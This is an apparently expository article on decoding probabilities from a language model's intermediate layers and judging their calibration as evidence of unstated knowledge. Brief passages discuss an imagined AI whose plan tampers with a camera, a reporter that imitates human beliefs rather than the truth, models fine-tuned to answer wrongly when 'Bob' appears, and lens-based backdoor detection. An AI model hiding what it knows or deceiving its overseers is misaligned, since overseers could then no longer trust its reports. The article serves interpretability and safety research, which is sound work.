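# Calibration of predictions decoded from a language model's intermediate layers as evidence about unstated knowledge

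## Hidden states, stated answers and unstated knowledge

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, choosing one, and repeating the process. It computes these probabilities through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that users never see. Researchers with access to the model's internals can convert hidden states into other probabilities, such as the probability that the right answer to a question is B, and check them against the facts.

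Sometimes these internal probabilities fit the facts better than the model's final probabilities or its stated confidence. Whether this shows that the model has unstated knowledge depends on how the researchers obtained the internal probabilities and in what way they are better, because one set of probabilities can fit the facts better than another without containing more information.

### One question through a transformer

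Most large language models are transformers, neural networks built from many similar layers. To see what happens inside one, we can use a sample multiple-choice question from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022): who was the first president of the United States? The options are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The text ends with "Answer:", and the model has to continue it.

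The text first has to become numbers. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives concrete sizes for two models that anyone can download. Both have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and represent each token by 2,880 numbers. In the larger model the vectors then pass through 36 layers. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

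$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. By the upper layers, attention can bring information from the question and all three options into the vector at "Answer:". The term $m_\ell$ comes from a feed-forward network that processes each token separately (in gpt-oss-120b, a router picks four of 128 such networks for each token).

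Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A hidden state from a middle layer is therefore the final hidden state minus what the remaining layers add.

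The running sum tends to get longer as the model adds more vectors to it, which is why transformers need normalisation, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains. The gpt-oss models divide a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiply each entry by a learned factor. They do this to the input of each attention and feed-forward block, but not to the running sum itself. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) notes that this arrangement, called pre-normalisation, is the most common one in recent models.

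After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every item in the vocabulary. The product is a list of 201,088 scores, called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole final step in one line, which in the notation above is

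$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

with $h_L$ for the last hidden state and $W_U$ for the unembedding. This $p$ is the output distribution.

Suppose the letters A, B and C receive logits of 1, 4 and 2. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6 and 7.4. Dividing each by the sum of the three, and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, gives answer probabilities of roughly 4%, 84% and 11%. Without lettered options, the model could spread its probability over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and many other wordings, and nobody could say which of these to add up. Kadavath and colleagues give this as a reason for showing the options, and they add that having one token per option probably makes it easier to get good probabilities.

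The final normalisation and unembedding can also be applied to earlier hidden states, because the hidden state after layer 12 has as many entries as the one after layer 36. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in the post *interpreting GPT*. A readout is any rule, trained or not, that turns hidden states into a probability or a probability distribution. An intermediate distribution is the output of a readout applied before the last layer. The idea comes from thinking of a transformer as refining a guess layer by layer, but a transformer doesn't have to work that way. As nostalgebraist concedes, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, while applying the unembedding to its intermediate states would give meaningless results.

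Every token has its own hidden state after every layer, so a researcher must choose both a token and a layer to read from. For the sample question, the natural choice is the last token before the answer. Models such as gpt-oss complicate this choice because they write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller gpt-oss model writes more than 20,000 tokens on average. A hidden state from just before the final answer reflects all that text, so a readout there may recover only what someone could have learned by reading the reasoning carefully.

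### Calibration and three sources of confidence

If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If only half of them are right, the model is overconfident, and if 90% are right, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

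Measuring calibration requires a correctness label and a numerical confidence for each answer. For multiple-choice questions, the label comes from the answer key. The confidence is less straightforward because it can come from several sources.

The output distribution is one. In the example, it assigns B a probability of 84%, which can be read without asking the model anything further.

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model first answers and is then prompted for its confidence, which it expresses by choosing one of ten classes. The model picks the tokens of a statement like "80% sure" in the same way as it picked "B", and no step in the calculation ties the stated 80% to the 84% in the output distribution. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's output probabilities can be well calibrated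 while its verbalised confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, and that verbalised confidence mixes two questions: whether the model is internally uncertain, and whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

Probabilities can also come from a readout of hidden states, such as an intermediate distribution over A, B and C or the output of a correctness probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is right. The model may never produce or use the resulting number itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe on layer 21 with the probability that the model writes in a tag at the end of its response, using questions about future events.

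P(True), a common measure from Kadavath and colleagues, falls between these categories. It is the probability a model assigns to "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) groups it with stated confidence because the model is rating an answer, but it comes from the model's output distribution for the true-or-false question. Kadavath and colleagues also train models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before anyone has proposed one. They treat P(True) as concerning the world and P(IK) as concerning the model, but caution that a model trained to estimate P(IK) might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than what it can answer itself. The same doubt applies to correctness probes.

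### The idea of latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information about the truth that a model holds internally but does not express in its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem of getting at this information its name. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage ends with the diamond in place. But a complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and its predicted footage would look just as good.

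Christiano and colleagues say that in such a case the predictor "knows" about the tampering, keeping the word in quotation marks. They reason that the predictor could not forecast what a tampered camera will show unless the tampering entered its calculation somewhere. This is a stronger basis for attributing knowledge to a model than the fact that someone can extract a correct answer from it, because the model uses the information in its own predictions.

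One remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, but people can supply training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor has inferred, would score as well as a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two differ only where people can be fooled, which is where the answers matter most. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the simulator scores higher in training because it reproduces them. Any readout trained on human judgements has a version of this problem, because it may track what the labellers would say rather than the truth as the model represents it.

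ARC has described the goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly, meaning questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. It is harder to check that the model knows the answer than that the answer is unambiguous.

A year after the report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a search that uses no truth labels. They argued that ordinary training can lead a model to produce false text. A model that imitates human writing may repeat human misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that raters cannot detect. But the model may still represent the truth, because it is useful for many tasks.

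Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-or-no question and forms two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". The researchers record the hidden states for both. From each group they subtract the group's average, to remove the trivial difference that one set ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". They then fit a linear map, followed by a function that squeezes its result between 0 and 1, to give each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. The fitting minimises, on average over the questions,

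$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Assigning 0.5 to everything would satisfy that term, so the other term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The formula does not determine which side is "true" and which is "false", since a consistent solution is equally good with the two swapped.

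However, truth may not be the only thing in the hidden states that flips between a statement and its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes the most prominent feature left after the subtraction is knowledge, when it may be something else. Other researchers have deliberately built cases in which the right answer and the stated answer differ. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, which makes it possible to test whether a readout finds the right answer when the model states a wrong one.

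All this work aims to find answers, and Contrast-Consistent Search uses probabilities as a means of finding them. The second term of its loss rewards extreme values, so there is no reason to expect answers it assigns a probability of 0.9 to be right nine times in ten. Calibration entered the discussion through work on a different kind of gap between a model's internal states and its output.

### A better answer, or a better sense of the answer

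A language model's intermediate layers might contain two kinds of unstated knowledge. The first is a better answer than the one the model gives, as when the output distribution favours A, a readout from an intermediate layer favours B, and B is right. The second is a better estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be right. Suppose the output and the readout both favour B, but the output assigns it a probability of 95% and the readout 70%. If the answers to many such questions are right 70% of the time, the readout is better calibrated on them than the output, even though both give the same answers.

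Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made much the same distinction in *Cognitive Dissonance*, which compares probes with direct queries to a model. They call a case "deception" when the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong, and "confabulation" when the answer is confidently wrong but the probe is uncertain. They kept the word "deception" for consistency with earlier papers and say it does not imply intent. They also describe a third case, "heterogeneity", in which probes and queries each do better on different groups of questions, so neither captures all the information in the other.

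A readout from a model's hidden states can be better calibrated than the model's output without containing any information about individual questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, but its output distribution gives 95% confidence every time. A readout that gives 70% every time is calibrated, but anyone could get that number from the model's past accuracy without looking at its hidden states. A second readout gives 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is equally well calibrated, and it also shows which answers are more likely to be right. That information is new only if the output distribution does not already contain it.

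Hidden states unsurprisingly contain information that the answer leaves out. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) studies models that look at an image and answer a question about it in one word, and a yes or no cannot carry everything that thousands of numbers can. The paper also repeats the standard warning that finding information in a hidden state with a probe shows that the information is available there, not that the model uses it. How much of this information counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) observes that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models. Its own definition is based on ranking right answers above wrong ones, and concerns better answers more than better confidence estimates.

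To get from a hidden state to a claim about unstated knowledge, a researcher has to decode, score, compare and infer, and each step can go wrong separately. The readout used for decoding may distort what the hidden state contains, or add something it learned from its own training data. Whether a mere change of scale counts as an improvement depends on the scoring measure. A fair comparison between a probe and the model must use the same questions and answers for both and allow for the help each received, because a probe has usually trained on labelled examples of the task while the model answers without any. Finally, the researcher has to infer from a difference between the two scores that the model has information about the truth that its answers leave out.

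## Turning a hidden state into a probability distribution

To get probabilities from a hidden state in the middle of a model, a researcher has to decide what, if anything, replaces the layers that normally follow it. The logit lens skips those layers. The tuned lens replaces them with a simple map trained to imitate the model's output, and the Jacobian lens replaces them with a map computed from the model's derivatives. A correctness probe is trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect and doesn't use the vocabulary.

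A readout can be trained to predict the model's output or the truth, and the choice affects what we can infer from the resulting probabilities. When the readout disagrees with the model's output, the explanation must be different in the two cases.

### Leaving out the later layers

The final hidden state is the one after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

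The logit lens, the method that nostalgebraist tried on GPT-2, sets the sum to zero and decodes what is left:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

This requires no training, and it works surprisingly well on GPT-2. *interpreting GPT* describes a typical progression from nonsense in some of the earliest layers, to words of roughly the right kind, to good guesses well before the last layer. In a text about GPT-3, after the words "model with 175", the lens shows "million" at some layers, but the model's final prediction is a comma instead of the correct "billion". The post gives two possible reasons the unembedding can decode earlier layers. A layer that adds to a running sum can easily leave most of it unchanged, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourages a model to spread a computation over many small changes. The post claims only that the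 middle layers often have the gist of the final prediction, and it warns that they may rank the top candidates in the wrong order and give miscalibrated probabilities.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens does worse on several other models. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The lens does somewhat better if it keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers before that one. With two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returns the input token, the one the model has just read, in more than half the layers.

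This could easily mislead someone who studies multiple-choice questions. If the text ends with "Answer:", the last input token is the colon. A lens that gives the colon nearly all the probability leaves very little for A, B and C. If the researcher rescales those three probabilities to sum to one, the result looks like any other set of answer probabilities.

Even where the lens gives sensible words, it can favour some of them systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distributions over all positions in a large sample of text, which gives one average probability $\bar q_\ell(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. They did the same for the output distribution, which gives $\bar p(v)$, and compared the two using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

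$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the averages match. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token drawn from the model's average output about 1/16 of the probability it has in that output, and at 5 bits about 1/32. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two open models that differ in size by a factor of 75, are only 0.0068 bits apart on this measure.

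Belrose and colleagues argue that the sequence of intermediate distributions, often described as a belief that the model revises layer by layer, can't be read as rational revision if it is biased. A rational agent's beliefs may change a great deal, but not in a direction that the agent could have predicted. If you expect that tomorrow's evidence will, on average, leave you 60% sure of something, you should already be 60% sure today. Suppose the lens at layer 10 regularly gives "the" a lower probability than the model's output does. Anyone who knows this could bet on "the" at layer 10's odds and make money on average.

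The argument applies to the numbers the lens produces. It doesn't show that the model itself computes irrationally, because the bias may come from leaving out the later layers. Zero bias is also a weak requirement, since a readout that ignored the text and gave each word's overall frequency would satisfy it.

### Fitting a lens to the model's output

Belrose and colleagues set out to relax two assumptions of the logit lens. One is that the later layers add nothing to the hidden state on average. If their average contribution isn't zero, the model may rely on it as a constant, and removing it gives the final normalisation and unembedding a kind of input they don't normally receive. A learned vector $b_\ell$ can replace the missing constant.

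The lens also assumes that a feature lies in the same direction at every layer. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with unusually large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden states. Even without them, the pattern of variation drifts steadily from layer to layer. A learned matrix $A_\ell$ can convert the earlier pattern into the later one. With both corrections, the logit lens becomes the tuned lens:

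$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U)$$

Multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector is called an affine map. The tuned lens has one for each layer, and training adjusts it to make the lens resemble the output distribution $p$ as closely as possible, averaged over texts $x$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot\mid h_\ell(x))\big)\right]$$

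The model's weights stay fixed. Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, and takes 250 steps on general text of the kind used in pretraining. Each step uses about 262,000 tokens, or about 66 million in total. Belrose and colleagues could train the lenses for all the layers of a model in under an hour on one machine with eight graphics cards. Training takes little compute partly because the method reuses the unembedding. For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss, each $A_\ell$ contains about 8.3 million numbers, whereas a new unembedding for that layer would contain 579 million.

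Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a lens gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. For the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. It was also much less biased than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

A lens trained on one model can also work on a model fine-tuned from it. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and compared it with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the Vicuna lens. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference. Researchers can therefore sometimes use an existing lens for a new chat model, though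 a close match over the whole vocabulary doesn't guarantee a close match on a few answer letters.

Researchers can also train the lens on the type of question under study. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can be used to explain closed ones, did this with BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens made little difference to the paper's results. The check was small, with 100 test prompts and one training run per lens, and it didn't measure calibration.

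A lens might match the output well for the wrong reasons, by picking up features that happen to go along with certain words but that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction. It looks for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. For a given direction $v$, the method replaces each hidden state's component along $v$ with the average component over the data, an operation written here as $r(h,v)$. It then measures how much the distribution $f$ that the lens produces changes:

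$$I(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\right]$$

The search finds the direction with the largest effect, then the direction at right angles to it with the largest effect, and so on. The researchers then erase these directions from the model's hidden states, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a negligible one on the model. In a related test on Pythia 160M, the contents of the ten most important directions were replaced with contents from another text. The lens and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways, especially at later layers, and the agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These results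 from two small models are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features the model uses, but they provide little evidence about whether the probabilities are the right size.

### What a perfectly trained lens would report

We can work out what the training target implies by imagining a tuned lens without the restriction to affine maps. Suppose it could assign any distribution to any hidden state. Take one hidden state $h$ and all the texts that lead to it. The average KL divergence over those texts is

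$$\text{constant} - \sum_v \mathbb{E}\left[p(v\mid x)\mid h\right]\log q(v\mid h)$$

where the constant does not depend on the lens. A sum of this form is smallest when the distribution inside the logarithm equals the one in front of it, so the best possible lens is

$$q^*(v\mid h) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(v\mid x)\mid h_\ell(x)=h\right]$$

The ideal lens gives the average of the model's output distributions over all texts that share a given hidden state. These distributions can differ between texts because the remaining layers also use attention to bring in information from other tokens, and the hidden state at one position may not contain that information.

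Two texts rarely produce exactly the same 2,880 numbers, so a lens with unlimited flexibility could map each text's hidden state to the model's output for that text. A real tuned lens can't do this because an affine map has to treat similar hidden states similarly. The formula is best understood as describing the training target, with the average taken over texts that the lens cannot distinguish.

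Whether such a lens is calibrated depends on the model. Suppose the output distribution gives the true probability of each next token given the text, $p(v\mid x)=P(v\mid x)$. Averaging true probabilities over all texts with the same hidden state gives the true probability given that hidden state, $P(v\mid h)$. Among all cases in which the lens gives a token 70%, the token then comes next 70% of the time. If the output is off by some error $e(v,x)$, the lens becomes

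$$q^*(v\mid h) = P(v\mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[e(v,x)\mid h\right]$$

The lens therefore reproduces any error that remains after averaging. If a model is 95% confident on every question and gets 70% right, a lens trained on its answers to those questions will also give 95% confidence.

But averaging can also remove errors. Suppose the same model instead gives 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, but gets 70% right in both halves. If the hidden state at some layer doesn't distinguish the two halves, the ideal lens averages the two confidences and gives 70% on every question. The lens is then perfectly calibrated and the output is badly calibrated, but the lens has no information about the truth that the output lacks. It is better calibrated only because it averages out a difference in confidence that was unrelated to accuracy.

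If the hidden state contains no useful information about the next token, the ideal lens returns the model's average output, which mostly reflects how common each token is. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found something similar in early layers, where predictions consist largely of very common tokens, such as determiners and prepositions.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ was practically the identity over roughly the first third of the layers. When they removed the constant $b_\ell$, the tuned lens gave almost the same distributions as the logit lens. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input at these depths, but the result shows only that its advantage over the logit lens comes from a constant, which is the same for every text. That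 constant can improve calibration a great deal without adding any information about a particular question.

The ideal lens has no bias in the sense of Belrose and colleagues, since its predictions are averages of the model's outputs and together average to the model's mean output. But it doesn't have to behave like a rational agent from one layer to the next. The argument about predictable updates assumes an agent that doesn't forget, and a layer can overwrite information that an earlier layer held.

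These averages are taken over the text used for training, usually ordinary web pages and books. Exam questions are a small and unusual sample of such text, so a lens that is calibrated on average could be far off on them. On unusual prompts, the remaining layers may also do something they seldom do elsewhere. The lens's prediction then reflects what normally follows from such a hidden state, while the output reflects what happened this time. Belrose and colleagues saw this when they gave models examples with false answers and found that the tuned lens did better than the output at some intermediate layers. The lens could not have done better by learning the right answers from an answer key, because it was trained without one.

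### Following the effect of a hidden state on later words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 to find the concepts that a model is using but is not about to output. Suppose a model has to give the colour of a planet and must first work out that the planet is Mars. A lens that predicts the output well will show the model's answer, "red", whereas the Jacobian lens is meant to show "Mars".

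The method starts by asking how a tiny change in a hidden state would affect the final hidden state, at the same token and at every later one. The answer is a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. These derivatives vary with the text, so the researchers average them over token positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the average is

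$$J_\ell[i,j] = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}[j]}{\partial h_{\ell,t}[i]}\right]$$

and the lens uses this matrix to carry the hidden state forward before decoding:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell J_\ell)\,W_U)$$

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses the method to look for backdoors in models, points out that the logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity. The two methods agree at the last layer.

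Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what a hidden state generally inclines the model to say from what it leads to in one text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how the current state influences outputs.

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted next token. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and tended to "skip ahead" to the eventual output. On questions that needed several steps, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept also changed the model's output about twice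 as much as erasing the direction from either other lens.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token distribution, and the ranking reversed. The tuned lens matched best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens came last through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", which is reasonable given their purpose, but it makes the Jacobian lens a poor source of calibrated answer probabilities.

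Much of the mismatch comes from how the lens is constructed. The softmax makes the scores add up to one, but they don't estimate the frequency of any event. The average Jacobian mixes effects on the next token with effects on much later tokens, so a score of 30% for "Mars" is neither a 30% chance that "Mars" comes next nor a 30% chance that it appears later. For the main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also computed the derivatives only as far as the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. They suggest this may be because the last layer specialises in calibrating next-token predictions. If they are right, their default lens skips the part of the model that adjusts its probabilities.

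*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the average Jacobian with the linear map that gives the best least-squares prediction of the model's average present and future final states from $h_\ell$. The two are equal if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, but real hidden states don't, and the layers in between are not linear. For Qwen3-8B, an open model, the resulting errors were larger in layers further from the output, which Yan and colleagues offer as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

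Their formula for the best map also contains a constant. The Jacobian lens has none, so it lacks the component that gave the tuned lens its advantage in early layers.

Researchers who use the lens generally treat its output as a ranking, which doesn't require a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% probability. Gurnee and colleagues sort the scores and read off the top words. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise by recording how high the words of a relevant name rank in the vocabulary. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how many of the top ten tokens belong to a list of words such as "false" and "untrue".

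Even for ranking tokens, the Jacobian lens doesn't always beat the logit lens. The logit lens ranks the model's own next token higher at all 11 intermediate layers of GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This alone is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, which also does worse on this kind of measure in Claude. More surprisingly, at a middle layer of the small model, it was also worse at predicting the following few tokens, even though its averaging over later positions should help it there. The two models are very small, with 124 and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Other researchers have reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger open model, using only 25 texts. Nobody has yet shown whether size explains the difference.

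### Training a probe on the truth

To train a correctness probe, a researcher asks the model many questions, records a hidden state for each, and marks each answer as right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$). The simplest probe is a logistic classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and squeezes it into a probability:

$$r(h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_\ell w + c)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ to minimise the log score on the marked answers. The result is a single probability that the model's answer is right, whereas a lens gives a distribution over possible tokens.

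With unlimited flexibility and data, the best correctness probe would output $P(\text{right}\mid h_\ell)$, the true frequency of right answers among questions with that hidden state. This frequency is not defined by the model's output distribution, so training the probe directly favors calibration, at least on questions like those in its training data, whereas a tuned lens is calibrated only as far as the model is.

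Part of that calibration comes for free. At the best value of $c$, the derivative of the log score with respect to $c$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i \left(r(h_i) - y_i\right) = 0$$

The probe's average probability on its training questions therefore equals the model's accuracy on them, whatever the hidden states contain. Even a probe trained on random numbers would match that accuracy. With enough questions, it would give roughly the same probability every time, and its calibration would come entirely from the answer key.

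A probe can also do better than that without finding any assessment by the model of its own answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 50% of chemistry questions. Its hidden states will almost certainly show each question's subject, so the probe can learn from the labels to report 90% for geography and 50% for chemistry. Those reports are well calibrated and help to identify wrong answers. But the probe learned the link between subject and accuracy from the labels, and the model may never have represented that link. Kadavath and colleagues had the same doubt about P(IK).

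Belrose and colleagues give a similar reason for training the tuned lens on the model's output. Training a probe on the truth rewards it for learning things that the model has not learned.

A probe trained on too little data can fail in the opposite direction. If there are fewer labelled questions than entries in the hidden state, some set of weights will usually separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty on large weights, training then pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the probe becomes far too confident on new questions. This overconfidence is visible only when the probe is tested on questions it was not trained on.

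### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose the output distribution gives answer B a probability of 95% and a readout from layer 20 gives it 70%. The possible explanations for the difference depend on the readout.

| Readout | Training target | What a disagreement with the output could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | The later layers changed the prediction. Or layer 20 represents the answer in a form that the unembedding can't read, or the model relies on a constant that the lens leaves out. |
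| Tuned lens | The model's output distribution, usually on general text | The later layers added information, discarded it or did something unusual on this prompt. Or the affine map missed something, or the question is unlike the training text. |
| Jacobian lens | None; it averages the model's derivatives | The hidden state promotes words that the model may use later. Or the linear approximation is poor. The size of the difference has no clear meaning, because the scores don't estimate the probability of B. |
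| Correctness probe | Labels that mark the model's answers as right or wrong | The hidden state contains information about likely errors that the output doesn't reflect. Or the labels taught the probe the model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy on this type of question. |

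## Scoring a decoded distribution

Researchers can't tell from one question whether the output's 95% or the layer's 70% is the better probability. They need many questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the probabilities. They also have to decide which event each probability refers to, and studies of intermediate layers differ on this.

### What counts as a layer's answer

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applies the logit lens to multiple-choice questions. It defines a layer's answer as the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, and the layer's confidence as that token's probability. The answer is correct if the token is the letter of the correct option.

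Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, ask models whether news articles are real or fake, with A and B as the options. They score the top token in the same way, but also compute a version that keeps only the probabilities of A and B, rescaled to sum to one.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, take the answer the model gives at its last layer, record the probability each earlier layer assigns to it, and compare that probability with whether the answer is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* also traces the final answer through the layers, using a tuned lens on 12 datasets and 5 models.

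These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a layer gives 40% to the word "The", 18% to one of the answer letters A, B and C, and 6% to each of the other two, with the remaining 30% spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Which letter gets 18% varies between questions. The model's final answer is always the letter to which the layer gave 18%, and 60 of the 100 answers are right.

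| What is scored | Confidence | Share right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token in the vocabulary ("The") | 40% | 0% | Overconfident by 40 points |
| Favoured letter, after rescaling A, B and C to sum to one | 60% | 60% | Perfectly calibrated |
| The model's final answer | 18% | 60% | Underconfident by 42 points |

Scoring the top token conflates whether a layer is ready to produce an answer letter with whether its confidence is well calibrated. Singh and colleagues note that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word, so they look for information in the upper layers. They found that the two versions of the calibration error differed by at most about 0.05. But they compared them at the last layer, where models do answer with letters, so the result is little evidence about the middle layers.

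Rescaling avoids this problem but can hide how little probability the letters had before rescaling, for example when a lens favours the colon after "Answer". A study that rescales should also report the total probability of the letters at each layer.

Scoring the final answer means that every layer is judged on the same set of answers. But a layer gets no credit for favouring a better answer than the one the model gives, so this method can only detect whether a layer better estimates how likely the model is to be right. Early layers may also give the final answer almost no probability. Their calibration error is then roughly the model's accuracy, so they look better calibrated on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

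It isn't always clear which event a study has scored. Joshi and colleagues define the answer as the top token in the whole vocabulary, but they report an accuracy of around 25% in the first layers of phi-2, which is what guessing among four letters would give. Singh and colleagues used the same definition and found an accuracy near zero in early layers, as expected if the top token is rarely a letter.

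### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Once we choose an event, each question gives us a probability $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. To draw a reliability diagram, we sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, we plot the share of events that happened against the average probability. A calibrated readout gives points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

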